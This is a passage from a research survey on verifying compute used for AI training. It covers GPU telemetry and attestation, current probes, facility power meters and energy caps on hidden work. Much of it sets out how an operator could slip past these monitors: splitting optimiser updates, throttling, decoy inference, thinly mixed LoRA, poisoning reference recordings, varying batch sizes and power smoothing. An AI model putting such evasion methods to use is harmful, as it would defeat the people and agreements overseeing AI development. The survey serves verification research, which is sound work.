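All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider monitoring its customers can assume this, but a verifier monitoring the provider can't, because the provider's software could invent or replay the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that an operator with full control of the machine can also reset or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. The two ways round this are to have the verifier clip its own current probe to the chip's power supply or to make the chip's readings trustworthy.

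Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for trustworthy readings. The monitor must be able to read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and tie each one to a new number, so that the operator cannot pass off an old recording as current. Secure boot, which lets a machine run only approved system software, must protect the monitoring program. Otherwise the operator could swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

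Signatures cannot guarantee that the sensor measured correctly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes secure meters and tamper-proofing among the components that verification hardware may need, and calls for research on protection against attackers as capable as states.

### What current chips can prove

Some of this technology is already available. In May 2026, Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre GPUs (Converge Digest, 2026). A program on the customer's machine sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia also offers attestation, in which the GPU signs a statement about its firmware and settings, and a remote Nvidia service checks this against the expected values daily or on request. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but older Hopper chips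 such as the H100 get only the monitoring.

Attestation can show that a chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, but the power and utilisation readings still come from a program on the operator's machine. Nvidia published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects, and an operator could presumably modify it too. The service is also voluntary. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

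Trust in the GPU's protected mode also depends on a protected environment in the main processor, which manages the data passing between the two, according to Intel's documentation. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken such environments in Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as outside the scope of its GPUs' protected mode, and a state that owns the data centre could mount such attacks.

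Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of the same features, in which a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. If secure boot also prevented the operator from leaving out certificates, the verifier would have a complete account of the chip's work and would no longer need to infer training from power readings. The features that make a chip's readings trustworthy might therefore also make many of those readings unnecessary. Developers have already built a limited version of these certificates, but the problem of recognising a model or dataset that the operator has deliberately scrambled remains unsolved.

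Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of chips are secure enough. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. In an agreement between the United States and China, the verifier might not trust the chip's manufacturer either. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

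A separate security device might avoid some of that expense. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all the chip's data and instructions pass. This guarantee processor could encrypt and sign the data and, if the parties wanted, enforce rules. Its design would ideally be open source, which should make it easier for two rivals to trust than a secret feature of an AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the hardware into new accelerators, retrofitting it to existing ones, and changing only firmware and software.

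In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described these guarantees as conceptual, and nobody had a finished device. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such changes take a long time to reach commercial production, so researchers need to start work before governments ask for them.

### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that a verifier could use without trusting the GPU or the machine it sits in. They give the chip a task and time the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

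Researchers tried three kinds of puzzle that put continuous load on the chip. In one, the chip has to find an input that gives a rare kind of hash, much as in Bitcoin mining. Another is a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, so the operator cannot speed it up by splitting it among many processors. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as most AI work. On Nvidia's T4, an older and smaller GPU, the hash puzzle took longer when a small language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a bigger one. The matrix puzzles showed a similar pattern on an H100.

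Their fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's fast memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the machine's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection. This delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to see in 550 trials. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, some of the random data no longer fitted and the delay appeared.

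The tests also burden honest operators. The three continuous puzzles use extra power, and the hash and sequential puzzles noticeably slow a model that is serving users. The memory test mostly avoids both problems but fills about three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip. The remaining 20 gigabytes could hold the training state of a model with roughly 1 to 2.5 billion weights, since training needs 8 to 16 bytes per weight. For inference, at two bytes per weight, they could hold only about 10 billion weights, so the test would hinder serving large models as well as training them.

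The tests also show only that the chip or its memory is in use, and both training and inference use them. They would be more helpful for checking an operator's claim that a chip is idle. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure false-alarm and detection rates, and they describe the results as statistical indicators, not proof. They try to prevent a different type of GPU from answering in the chip's place, but accept that an identical GPU elsewhere could do so. In a data centre with thousands of identical chips, the verifier would probably have to challenge many of them at once to rule that out.

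## What does a current probe on a single chip reveal?

An operator can falsify a chip's report of its own power use, but the chip still draws current through a cable, and a verifier can measure that current with a coil clamped around the cable. When the current changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too, which produces a voltage in the coil. The voltage is higher when the current changes faster, so a small circuit can add up the voltage over time to reconstruct the rise and fall of the current. The coil makes no electrical contact with the wires, and the measurement involves no software on the GPU.

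Gargiulo and Kulp put a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second, compared with one a second for Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry. The coil doesn't respond to a steady current, or to changes slower than about 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure the chip's power draw in watts. It does show slower events indirectly, because the rapid ripple in the current is strong when the chip is under heavy load and weak during a lull.

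### Why the optimiser update stands out

The most useful lull comes at the optimiser update, which moves a lot of data but does very little arithmetic. In the standard method, the chip reads and writes four numbers for each weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. This takes 16 bytes of memory traffic and about a dozen arithmetic operations per weight, according to *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp trained most of their models on 4,096 tokens at a time, so at six operations per weight per token, the chip did about 25,000 operations per weight before each update.

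Kukreja and colleagues could move data through an H200's memory at no more than about 4,250 gigabytes per second. At that speed, updating a model with eight billion weights, which means moving 128 gigabytes, takes at least 30 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are almost idle during that time. The current dips during the update because memory traffic draws much less power than arithmetic, as *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found by breaking down the power draw of an H100.

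The dip is short compared with the rest of the training step. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, timed the phases for six language models on A100 GPUs. The forward pass took 29–34% of the step and the backward pass 58–65%, leaving 3–11% for the update and the synchronisation between chips. The update's length depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text, so its share of the step shrinks with larger batches.

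A slow sensor can easily blur a drop this brief. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power during fine-tuning and serving, mostly at ten readings a second. Their recordings show a much longer drop whenever a fine-tuning run pauses to save its progress, whereas a chip that serves users continuously does not fall back to idle power. But a developer can choose how often to save, and would find it harder to do without updates.

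### Sorting five-second recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. For each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, they recorded ten traces of inference and thirty of training, with ten each for full fine-tuning, LoRA and a method that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 traces covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

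They reduced each trace to 30 numbers, mostly the shares of the signal in different frequency bands. None of these numbers depends on the signal's overall strength, which seems wise because Wang and colleagues found that both training and serving push a GPU towards its power limit under heavy load. They then used a pair of random forests, the type of classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's work, to determine whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training. On models left out of its training data, the classifier correctly sorted 97% of traces into training, inference and non-AI work. Labelling every trace as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

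The probe was much faster than necessary. Accuracy never fell below 92% as the researchers reduced the sampling rate in steps from ten million readings a second to 38,000. A slower recorder would be cheaper and might leak fewer of the operator's secrets, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure this. Kulp also leads a team that studies such leaks. The team wants to steal prompts, answers or weights from a data-centre GPU fitted with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

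### Four disguises

The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference, as an operator might. They split the update into small pieces, throttled the chip, mixed training with decoy inference, and mixed a small amount of LoRA training into a long stream of inference. They recorded each of these four disguises ten times on each of the 17 models, which added 680 traces.

The table shows how often the classifier recognised the disguised traces as training. The ranges are 95% intervals that reflect how much the results varied between models.

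| Disguise | Detected by a classifier built from ordinary work | Detected by a classifier that had also seen the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Update split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Thinly mixed LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Thinly mixed LoRA, with an extra rule for dips | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Thinly mixed LoRA, which was also the hardest disguise for the telemetry classifier, escaped so often because the update filled only about 1% of each trace. The 30 numbers describe the trace as a whole, so such a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures the deepest dip in the strength of the ripple:

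depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level)

A steady signal scores close to 0 and complete silence scores 1. The thinly mixed LoRA traces typically scored about 0.68, so the ripple fell to roughly a third of its usual strength. If the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal within it lies below 10 kilohertz, the rule changes the verdict from inference to training. The frequency condition is meant to exclude moments when the chip is idle, which produce mostly high-frequency noise.

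When Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold on part of the ordinary recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier that had seen three disguises. With a decision every five seconds, that is more than 400 extra false alarms per chip per day. The figure of at least 98% is also a little optimistic, since they wrote the rule to catch this particular disguise. An operator who knew about the rule would try to get round it, and the researchers did not test that.

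The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That is far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. LoRA also limits what the model can learn, which is another drawback for a cheater.

Two choices in the recordings also make it harder to apply these results to a working data centre. The inference traces cover only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. The researchers also adjusted the length of the training steps where necessary so that every training trace contained at least one complete update. If a step takes ten seconds, as in the DeepSeek-R1 example, about half of all five-second windows will contain no complete update, so the verifier would need longer recordings.

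### Recording the permitted work instead

A classifier like this learns to recognise training from examples the verifier has collected. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that this would work against a state, which might run different models, software or even chips, and could write code specifically to confuse the classifier.

They suggested starting from the permitted work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were doing a specific permitted job, such as serving a given model on 128 H100s, and record the signals it produced. After that they would need only the signals, and would ask to see the code again if the signals no longer matched the record. To escape detection, hidden training would have to resemble that specific job, a much narrower requirement than resembling inference in general.

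Even temporary access to code is a lot to ask of a rival state. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the model answer harmless questions, since a chip should behave much the same whether users ask about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors might have to live on site, with little contact with their own country, until the secrets they had seen were out of date. They would need access to the code again whenever the operator introduced a type of work with a different signal.

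Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne published a test of this idea in November 2026, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The test used one H200 and the same type of coil as Gargiulo and Kulp, but the recordings were continuous and totalled 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

Kimpson's detector is an isolation forest. It makes random cuts through the data and gives a high anomaly score to any window of the recording that takes only a few cuts to separate from the others. It learned only from recordings of declared work, with no examples of training. The threshold was set so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. Every second, the monitor scored the latest five-second window of current, and it raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceeded the threshold.

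Kimpson tried five disguises: alternating training with inference, running both on the chip at once, varying the timing of training steps, padding, and lowering the chip's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. On the main test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that the recording had not cut short, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, probably from the previous episode.

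The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated tokens for only about 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour. It also did not include any reading of prompts.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a conventional classifier on recordings from the same GPU, including examples of training. It also caught all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of token generation. On this evidence, the main advantage of a reference recording is that the verifier can build the detector without anticipating the operator's disguises.

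Classifiers built from someone else's recordings were less reliable. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the three runs completely. The test was not quite fair, because the equipment differed and Kimpson's version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own traces. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which kind of error to expect.

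### Loud and silent failures

Inspectors have to make the reference recording on the operator's chip, while the operator controls what the chip is running. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear arms control, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is authentic.

A bad reference can make the monitor raise alarms on permitted work, in which case the verifier can tell that something is wrong. It can also make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work, and the verifier could then easily mistake the absence of alarms for compliance.

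If the reference recordings leave out a declared job, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor flagged 99.97% of the chip's idle time and all prompt reading. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would soon notice and could add the missing recordings.

The monitor can fail silently because its reference has two parts, the recordings the detector learns from and the recordings that set the threshold. In one test, the detector learned only from token generation, but the threshold recordings also included idle time. The detector scored idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

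An operator could cause the same problem deliberately by training while the inspectors are recording. The threshold allows 5% of the recordings used to set it to score above it, so if training makes up about 5% of those recordings, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of declared work (about 28 minutes), the detector missed every window of a run in which training and inference shared the chip.

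If the other part of the reference contains training, the detector treats training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the data the detector learned from, it no longer flagged any of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged LoRA.

One remedy is for inspectors to witness the recording and make sure that the chip does only the declared work. But Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they see is the code that is running. Inspectors would also need more than one visit, because in a rough check, a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary token generation on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions.

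Inspectors can also run some training themselves and check that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of such a test run. The monitor that failed because of the idle recordings flagged only 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed it. But when the threshold recordings included 18 windows of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the shared run. The known training therefore has to resemble the hidden training that the verifier is worried about. This brings back some of the guesswork about disguises that the reference recording was meant to avoid.

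### Undeclared work and training

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something its operator had not declared, which may or may not have been training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score cannot distinguish them. While the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, but the conventional classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged a run that calculated updates and discarded them, so no model improved.

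This is not a fault if the agreement requires operators to declare all their work, because any departure then deserves an explanation. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not itself establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to change plans. The alarms would be much less useful under an agreement that banned only large training runs and required no declarations, because many would concern permitted work.

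### From one chip to a data centre

Both studies measured a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, about 4,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-R1. All the declared AI work came from that one model. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of users would need recordings of each type of work, and Kimpson did not test how large the reference would become. A broader reference might also make hidden training harder to distinguish from declared work. The margin was already thin. In the run that came closest to escaping detection, the lowest window scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimates that other calibration recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641.

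Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the thinly mixed LoRA that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp call their four disguises a limited set, and think researchers should next look for ones that are harder to detect but still allow full fine-tuning. Neither study recorded training spread over many chips, which might be easier to recognise because the chips pause to exchange gradients.

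The probe also has to stay where the verifier put it. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch it, although it sits in the operator's building. Kimpson also notes that the probe misses any current the GPU draws through its slot in the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes would need protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. Protecting and monitoring one coil and one recorder per chip would be a huge undertaking in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues think that a realistic agreement would rarely allow a verifier to measure so close to the GPU.

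## What can a power meter for a whole facility detect, and what can it miss?

A verifier could meter the power supply of a whole building or a rack instead of fitting a coil to every chip. Kimpson and colleagues think such a meter would be easier to add to an existing data centre and to protect against tampering. It would take perhaps ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the coil in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and each reading would combine the power drawn by thousands of chips, the cooling and everything else on the supply.

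The amount of power alone reveals little. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a load of 10 megawatts (MW), about what ten thousand H100s draw, is not enough to identify a building as an AI data centre. An operator could also generate some of its own power, so the verifier would have to meter every supply. Changes in power over time are more useful, because they can show that a large training run is under way. A meter can also limit how much computing the operator could hide, but only very loosely on its own.

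### The rhythm of training

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the power swings when thousands of chips pause together to combine their gradients. A chip can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. Because the chips do this in step, a single data centre's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts.

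When the power draw of N chips rises and falls in step, the swing in their combined draw is N times as large as one chip's. If the chips fluctuated independently, as they do when serving separate users, the combined fluctuation would grow only with the square root of N. For 10,000 chips, the combined swing is 10,000 times one chip's if they are in step, but only 100 times if they are independent. A facility meter can therefore detect a rhythm that is almost invisible on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because the chip had no others to wait for.

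The sources differ on how fast power use rises and falls. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. Choukse and colleagues found most of the swing between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, but say that dips can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. Uptime Institute, in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), describes large steps every few seconds and says that inference does not create similar patterns.

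Kimpson and colleagues search only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, or one cycle every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A run with ten-second steps, as in the DeepSeek-R1 example, would be too slow for this range. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

The rhythm also drifts. Every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift training speed by another 1–2%.

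### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to look for one frequency that stands out over the whole recording. If the rhythm drifts, its strength spreads over many frequencies and none stands out. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a Viterbi tracker, a method developed for passive sonar and also used to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, and divides this by the median for that frame. The logarithm of the result, L, is high where a frequency stands out. A training run should produce a high value in every frame, at a frequency that changes only gradually. The tracker therefore looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

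V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36

The tracker subtracts one point from a path's score for each move to a neighbouring frequency, so a move is worthwhile only if it gains more than one point, for instance because the signal there is more than 2.7 times as strong. This penalty lets the path follow a slow drift but stops it from jumping between random peaks. At each frame, the tracker keeps only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies and extends those, so it does not have to try all of the about 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

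The tracker finds a best path in any recording, including one of pure inference. In one such example, the path joined random peaks and scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold so that 1% of windows without a large training run would exceed it.

The tracker was tested on simulated data centres in which one job took 90% of the AI workload's peak power and small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. It detected every large training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift tested. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

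A fairly simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second mixes each high phase with the low phase next to it, which cancels much of the swing and reduces detection to 32%. Two readings a second are enough only because rhythms too fast for the meter show up as slower ones, much as a wheel on film can appear to turn slowly. A meter that filters out these false rhythms would need about 3.4 readings a second.

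Existing sensors may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power system of a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. The built-in rack meters there average power over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds. A verifier would want its own meter in any case, because the operator controls the existing ones.

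The detection rates are less certain than they look because all the traces were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training traces with Ko and Zhu's model, which was built to study power grid stability. That model draws on published measurements, such as an average 30% drop in power while the chips synchronise, but Ko and Zhu say that measurements from the newest facilities are not public. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues devised it themselves from descriptions of how serving systems work and have not compared it with measured traces. If power use during real inference is more rhythmic than in their model, the tracker's false alarm rate will exceed 1%.

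### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows exactly how the detector works. They tried eight types of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. Five types never hid a run: making step boundaries irregular, moving the rhythm towards the edge of the search range, making phase transitions more gradual, filling the quiet phases with extra work, and mixing the run with other jobs. A deliberately drifting rhythm hid at most 3% of windows. Random pauses between steps hid up to 24% of windows, but at that setting training took about 2.6 times as long.

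Varying the amount of work in each step was the only disguise that worked well. This never leaves the chips idle, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing.

A training program usually adds up the gradients from several small batches of text before it updates the weights. More batches give a more accurate gradient, with diminishing returns. In a standard approximation, an update based on B batches achieves a share of the progress of a perfect update equal to

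B / (B + B₀),

where B₀ depends on the model and its data. Kimpson and colleagues measured a B₀ of about 14 in a small language model. An update with 8 batches then achieves 8/22, or 36%, and an update with 64 achieves 64/78, or 82%. The longer step uses eight times as much data for only 2.3 times the progress.

They tested two versions of this disguise. One includes some very long steps, which triple the average step length. The other keeps the average the same as in undisguised training. The table also shows how many runs the verifier would catch by watching for longer than five minutes.

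| | Some very long steps | Average length unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computing to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. If a share p of the simulated windows score at least as high, the verifier multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A window that ranks in the top 1% multiplies the total by at least 5, while a typical window without a large run multiplies it by about 0.7. The total starts at 1, and the alarm goes off at 1,000. When there is no large run, the multipliers average 1, so the total has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier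 watches. This assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, which may not be true in a real data centre. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, there were three false alarms.

The 87% detection rate is an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms. The runs that escaped detection had rhythms in a particular range, and for 25 of the 200 runs the test would probably never raise an alarm. An operator who knew this could try to choose a rhythm in that range, so the detection rate might then be much lower. A statistically better version of the tracker helped only a little, raising detection in a single window from 28% to 36%.

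Needing 93% more computing is a deterrent to a company but would probably not stop a state, which could use about twice as many chips or take about twice as long. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million weights, and it fell to 81% when both the disguised and undisguised runs used better training settings. Nobody knows whether it would be higher or lower for a model thousands of times larger.

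### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of them: a program that calculates weight updates and discards them, one that calculates only gradients, non-AI software with a similar cycle, a chip's power controller, and inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. They tested three classifiers that used more features of the trace than the tracker does, and each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from each of these loads as training.

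A cheater has no reason to imitate training, so the main worry is false accusations. Some ordinary inference may have a rhythm in its power use, for example when a group of servers only processes prompts or when a large batch of questions runs overnight. Hardware can also produce a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power management on real A100s caused a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times per second. The controllers on different cards should not be synchronised, so this cycle ought to matter less in a large facility.

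Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by listing the frequencies that their instruments produce and excluding them. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but it would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew the list could train at one of the excluded frequencies.

More detailed measurements would not always show whether a facility is training a model, because a program that discards its updates can draw the same power as real training at every moment.

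### Power smoothing

Data centres may soon remove the rhythm from training's power use to protect the grid, even if they aren't trying to hide the training. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warn that regular swings in demand can match the natural frequencies of turbines and transmission lines and damage equipment. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations in the grid when its output swung by about 200 MW, and large training jobs could cause bigger swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection requirements that would limit how strongly a data centre's demand can oscillate.

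One method is to give the chips extra work during the quiet phases. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this and slows training by less than 5%. Meta's version runs all the time and reduces the extra work when the real work needs the chip. According to Ardestani and colleagues, it eliminated the training pulses on a very large cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. Nvidia has added controls to its GB200 generation that limit how fast a chip's power can change and how low it can fall.

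Another method is to store energy in the racks. In *EasyRider* (2026), Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford built a 10-kilowatt prototype that filters out the swings without changing the training software. Their later paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), puts the parts for a unit of that size at $3,500. At this price, the parts for enough units to cover all 150 MW of Meta's data centre would cost about $53 million, or some $630 per accelerator. That is cheap compared with the accelerators, and much cheaper than doubling the amount of computing.

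Kimpson and colleagues accept that a battery large enough to flatten the load would erase the signal at the facility meter, though they did not simulate one. The verifier could place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs meters there too, and loses much of the convenience of measuring the whole building.

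Moving the meter does not help against smoothing by software, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. In the simulations, filling the quiet phases never hid a run from the tracker, but Meta's measurements suggest that real smoothing can remove the pulses entirely. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a smoothed cluster to check their simulations against. If smoothing becomes standard, a very flat load will not be suspicious either.

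### A limit on hidden computing

A verifier could also ignore the rhythm and check whether the total energy used leaves room for undeclared work. Every operation takes energy, so a chip that secretly does more work should use more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide from this check.

They start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

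power = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, which the chip draws whether or not it computes. But r depends on what the chip is doing. On an A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Most of this 25-fold difference comes from the number format, since arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes far less energy than on 32-bit numbers. The values themselves also change r by a factor of nearly two, because multiplying zeros flips fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers.

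The same energy can therefore pay for a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. Suppose the operator declares a certain amount of work, and the verifier has confirmed that it ran and in which format. The verifier does not know its exact cost per operation, only that it lies between r_low and r_high. To avoid false accusations, it has to accept any total up to the most that honest work could use:

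r_high × declared operations + highest overhead

A cheater would run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden work. If each hidden operation costs at least r_hidden, then

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + range of overhead energy] / r_hidden.

This is the energy cap. It is convenient to measure both kinds of work against the chip's capacity, meaning the number of declared-format operations it could do in the same time at full speed. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, the cap becomes

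hidden work ≤ s × h + b,

where s = (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden, and b is the part that comes from the overhead. The more declared work there is, the more energy the operator can disguise as part of it.

The hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves only a share 1 − h of the time free. If the chip can do hidden operations γ times as fast as declared ones, the capacity cap is

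hidden work ≤ γ × (1 − h).

Both caps apply, so the smaller one sets the limit.

### The numbers for an A100

For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured costs of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. To find the cost of hidden work, they added increasing amounts of it to a fixed ten-second job and recorded how much the total energy rose. The cheapest 8-bit operations added at least 0.51 pJ each. This gives

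s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14.

The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, depending on whether the card was cold or had just finished heavy work, and allowing for errors in the readings. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this difference of 41.2 watts gives

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26.

The A100 can do 8-bit operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so γ is 2. The energy cap rises as the declared work increases, while the capacity cap falls, so the cheater does best where they meet:

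2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1 − h), which gives h ≈ 0.42.

At that point, the limit on hidden work is 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16, or 116% of the chip's full-speed capacity in the declared 16-bit format. The limit can exceed 100% because the declared work leaves 58% of the time free, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, the energy reading cannot rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than it could have done declared ones in the whole period.

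This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach, because the calculation assumes the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work all at once. To see how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. In each pair, the honest run did its declared work with values that take more energy to process, then sat idle. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations with values that take less energy, then filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until it used about as much energy as the honest run. It passed the check while hiding up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

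The hidden operations in this test used only about 0.54 pJ each. In measurements on parts of a real language model, an operation used at least 2.53 pJ, nearly five times as much. The test shows that a large amount of arithmetic can go undetected, but useful training would use up the spare energy much sooner. Developers usually train large models in 16-bit formats, and if the verifier can assume that the hidden work uses them too, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

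### Tightening the limit

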